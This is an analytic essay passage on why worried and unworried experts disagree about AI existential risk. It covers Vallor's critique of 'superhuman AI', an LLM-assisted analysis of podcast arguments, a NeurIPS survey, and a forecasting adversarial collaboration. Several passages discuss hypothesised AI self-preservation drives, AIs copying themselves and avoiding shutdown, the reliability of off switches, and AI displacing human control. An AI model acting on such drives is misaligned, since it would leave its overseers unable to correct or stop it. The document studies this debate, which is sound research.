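The philosopher Shannon Vallor comes closer to defending humanity's special status, and she does it openly. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that calling AI systems "superhuman" shrinks people's idea of what a human being is. She takes the word to mean having human qualities to a greater degree. On her account, Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than people do, not because he can fly. Cheetahs run faster than people, but nobody calls them superhuman. In her view, today's AI systems feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world, so solving problems faster doesn't make them superhuman.

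At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, who often warns about superhuman AI. He interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?", and then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations as a brain. Vallor didn't object to the idea that the brain might be a kind of computer, but she was shocked that Bengio seemed to treat human intelligence as nothing more than the ability to complete tasks. He later returned to her question and was more conciliatory.

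She thinks companies encourage this. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out everything people do that has no market price. She asks whether spending a day on things that can't be ticked off a list makes someone less intelligent.

Bengio and Vallor were partly talking about different things. Bengio uses "superhuman AI" for a system that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks. His warning would be just as strong if he used that description instead, because a machine doesn't need an inner life to break into a power station. Vallor might agree, since she says she shares his concern about putting powerful, unreliable AI systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons, and about the urgent need to govern them better.

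A critic might say that she is simply showing the AI Effect, since she stresses love, play and conscience just as machines master language. That may be partly true, and she doesn't hide it, but it wouldn't make her wrong. She hopes AI's emotional shortcomings will remind people what they value about themselves, an idea she borrows from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed that people cherished the skill of cooking more after the microwave oven arrived. On this view, the people in Santoro and Monin's experiment may have been rediscovering something important rather than protecting their pride.

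Vallor writes that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. Recent results make this harder to defend as a claim about tasks. AI systems improved enormously within a year on the test of freelance jobs that alarmed Paul Christiano. But those jobs are paid work, which Vallor refuses to treat as the measure of intelligence. No score on the test could settle whether a system is conscious, or whether playing with a child is a task that somebody could do better.

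Her objection also applies to the usual definition of superintelligence, which refers to nearly every field "that matters". People who worry about losing control mean the fields that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Vallor would ask why friendship and wisdom don't matter too. A machine could far surpass people in every skill that gives it power over them but still have less, by her standards, of what makes a human life worth living than the people it controlled.

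## What do worried and unworried experts disagree about?

If the fear of superintelligence came mainly from a wish to keep humans dominant, worried experts should have that wish and unworried ones should lack it. The two sides would then disagree more about what is good or bad than about what AI will do. Three research projects on how each side reasons partly test this, although none asked people directly about human supremacy.

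### Eight years of podcast interviews

Lex Fridman conducts hours-long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures, and often asks them about the dangers of AI. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to analyse what his guests said between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models worked separately at each step, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

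The models summarised each guest's views on AI, then broke the arguments into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into definitions, present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They also added premises that a speaker had taken for granted. This matters for the test because people often leave their values unstated, and the models had to add 42.5% of the value judgements.

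The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for the specific claims on which the speakers disagreed.

A *root* disagreement is one that doesn't depend on any other. For example, the models found seven disagreements between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, three of which were roots. LeCun often compares AI to turbojets, which became safe step by step, while Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models traced this disagreement to a root one about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The disagreement about turbojets would disappear if the two men agreed on that. The other two roots were whether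 well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try.

The *expected share* is the share of disagreements that would be of each kind if people were equally likely to disagree about anything they mentioned. If a fifth of the premises in two arguments are forecasts, the expected share for forecasts is also a fifth. The table gives the averages for existential risk.

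| What the speakers disagree about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Two-thirds of the roots of the disagreement concern forecasts or cause and effect, and only one in nine concerns values. Even that share overstates the role of human standing, because it includes any claim that something is good or bad, such as a claim that slowing down research would be wrong.

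The result for values is less clear when the researchers count all disagreements instead of only the roots, because values then make up 16.1%, almost exactly the expected share. So the two sides disagree over values about as often as they bring them up, but many of these disagreements follow from one about something else. For instance, someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction will naturally think pausing its development is a waste.

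The low figure doesn't seem to come from the models failing to recognise conflicts over values. When the researchers used the same method on what guests said about AI and human relationships, values made up 29.6% of the roots. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with her company's AI companion made users feel better. Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such benefits but preferred real human interaction, and the models classified all three of their disagreements as about values. The debate about relationships was much smaller, though, and its share of values was not significantly higher than expected.

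A more serious limit is that a value both sides share doesn't show up as a disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and Yampolskiy's fear may depend heavily on that value. The study therefore can't rule out that worried guests favour humans. But this shared value can't explain why Yampolskiy is afraid and LeCun isn't.

The guests disagreed over values when they discussed whether AI might be humanity's successor. Four optimists argued that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out. One thought extinction through AI would be less bad than extinction through a biological disaster, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose. Many worried scientists would find no comfort in this forecast even if they accepted it.

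### Guests who blamed films or pride

The appendix groups the guests' arguments about existential risk by the mechanism they rely on. Only two speakers blamed the fear on fiction and culture, arguing that a century of stories about robot takeovers had taught people to expect one. One blamed status anxiety, saying that prominent men in science were used to being the cleverest people around and felt threatened by a machine that might be cleverer. Five argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. Ten made the optimists' most common argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

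The charge of science fiction fits four of the worried guests, who described a hostile uprising like those in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. But twelve relied on the argument that a superintelligence would pursue goals that didn't match human welfare. Six worried guests also questioned their opponents' motives, saying that complacency, denial or similar failings were delaying work on safety. Only three guests blamed the fear on fiction or status.

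These counts come from one man's interviews, and his guests are not a representative sample of experts. Some work in the media or politics rather than AI. Critics who call the fear science fiction in books and articles may never have been on the programme.

The researchers also make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. The study is evidence of what people argue in public, and their private motives could be quite different.

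The percentages also depend heavily on the models' judgement. Two doctoral students checked the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and both accepted 196 without reservation. But they didn't check the later steps, in which the models found and classified the disagreements. On existential risk, the two models that worked separately found the same conflict 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location only 60% of the time, so the figures in the table are less precise than the decimals make them look. Still, the models would have to be badly wrong for values to be the main source of disagreement, since causal roots were more than three times as common.

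### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put the question to AI experts more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. This response rate of about 10% is similar to that of the AI Impacts surveys. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9.3% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

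Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered this part.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
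| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected AIs to remain tools without goals of their own tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two groups thus disagree largely about whether an advanced AI would be a tool or an agent.

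The three professional groups hardly differed over whether such drives would emerge. They differed much more over the off switch, which safety researchers overwhelmingly rejected as a guarantee. On these figures, a tendency to see human-like drives in machines does little to explain why safety researchers are more worried, because the other groups expected those drives almost as much.

The question about AI welfare comes closest to testing for prejudice against machines. If worried people disliked non-human minds, they should be less willing to accept that an AI's welfare might matter. The safety researchers were the most willing, although with seven people this could easily be chance. Across the whole sample, answers to this question had little connection with people's other beliefs. However, someone can care about an AI's welfare and still want humans to remain in charge, so the answers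 don't rule out a wish for dominance.

People's beliefs were also related to what they wanted. Those who thought people should build AGI soon gave the off switch an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought people should never build it. Confidence in the off switch may make people more willing to build AGI, or people eager to build it may persuade themselves the switch will work. Worried people could equally be looking for reasons for a dislike they already had.

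Few respondents knew the worried side's theory well. Only 21% said they knew "well" or "a fair amount" about instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals make self-preservation and resources useful. Field's abstract describes this 21% as the share who had heard of the concept, which contradicts the paper's own results. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The share who had heard of it must therefore be above 37%, because it also includes some of the 63%.

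Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that the risks were overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of respondents who knew that field well or fairly well thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

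Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But people who aren't worried have less reason to read about safety, and those who join a safety fellowship were probably worried before they applied. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally argue that the worry comes from not understanding the engineering.

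The survey included a small experiment that could have helped to settle which causes which. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four texts: a warning by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The readings changed opinions very little, and the differences between their effects were too small to distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that a short explanation would alarm most sceptics, but people spent less than five minutes reading, so it doesn't show what months of study would do.

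### Eight weeks of argument

An earlier project gave the two sides much longer to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were subject experts. The project recruited the worried participants through Open Philanthropy, its funder, and the wider effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried participant spent 31.

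The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A prosperous world under AI rule would not count, so disliking the idea of machines in charge was no reason to give a higher estimate.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
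|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The worried experts changed their estimates only slightly, and the sceptics' arguments had little to do with it. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart.

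The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events that would change people's estimates the most and would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make sceptics more worried, and its absence would make worried experts less worried. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the finding at 20% might raise her risk estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't.

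The institute expected the answer to the METR question to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Palisade's shutdown tests and the attack on Hugging Face came after these 2023 estimates, so the estimates are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

The groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts.

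The sceptics didn't assume humans would stay in control either. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median worried expert said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low within the next thousand years, not far below the worried experts' 40%. Some also considered their own low estimates for this century alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

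*Why They Disagree* cites this project as independent evidence that the dispute is not mainly a moral one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the participants were looking for events that could change a probability, and that search could not have turned up a disagreement over whether humans deserve to rule. But the large gap between the groups was about whether a catastrophe would happen this century, not whether it would be bad.

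The two groups also approached evidence differently. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Worried experts gave such reasoning more weight and pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. This difference could keep the two groups disagreeing for years even if they want the same future.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about the risk. The institute thinks people would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but some might simply follow their friends, which would be a kind of loyalty to colleagues rather than to the human species.
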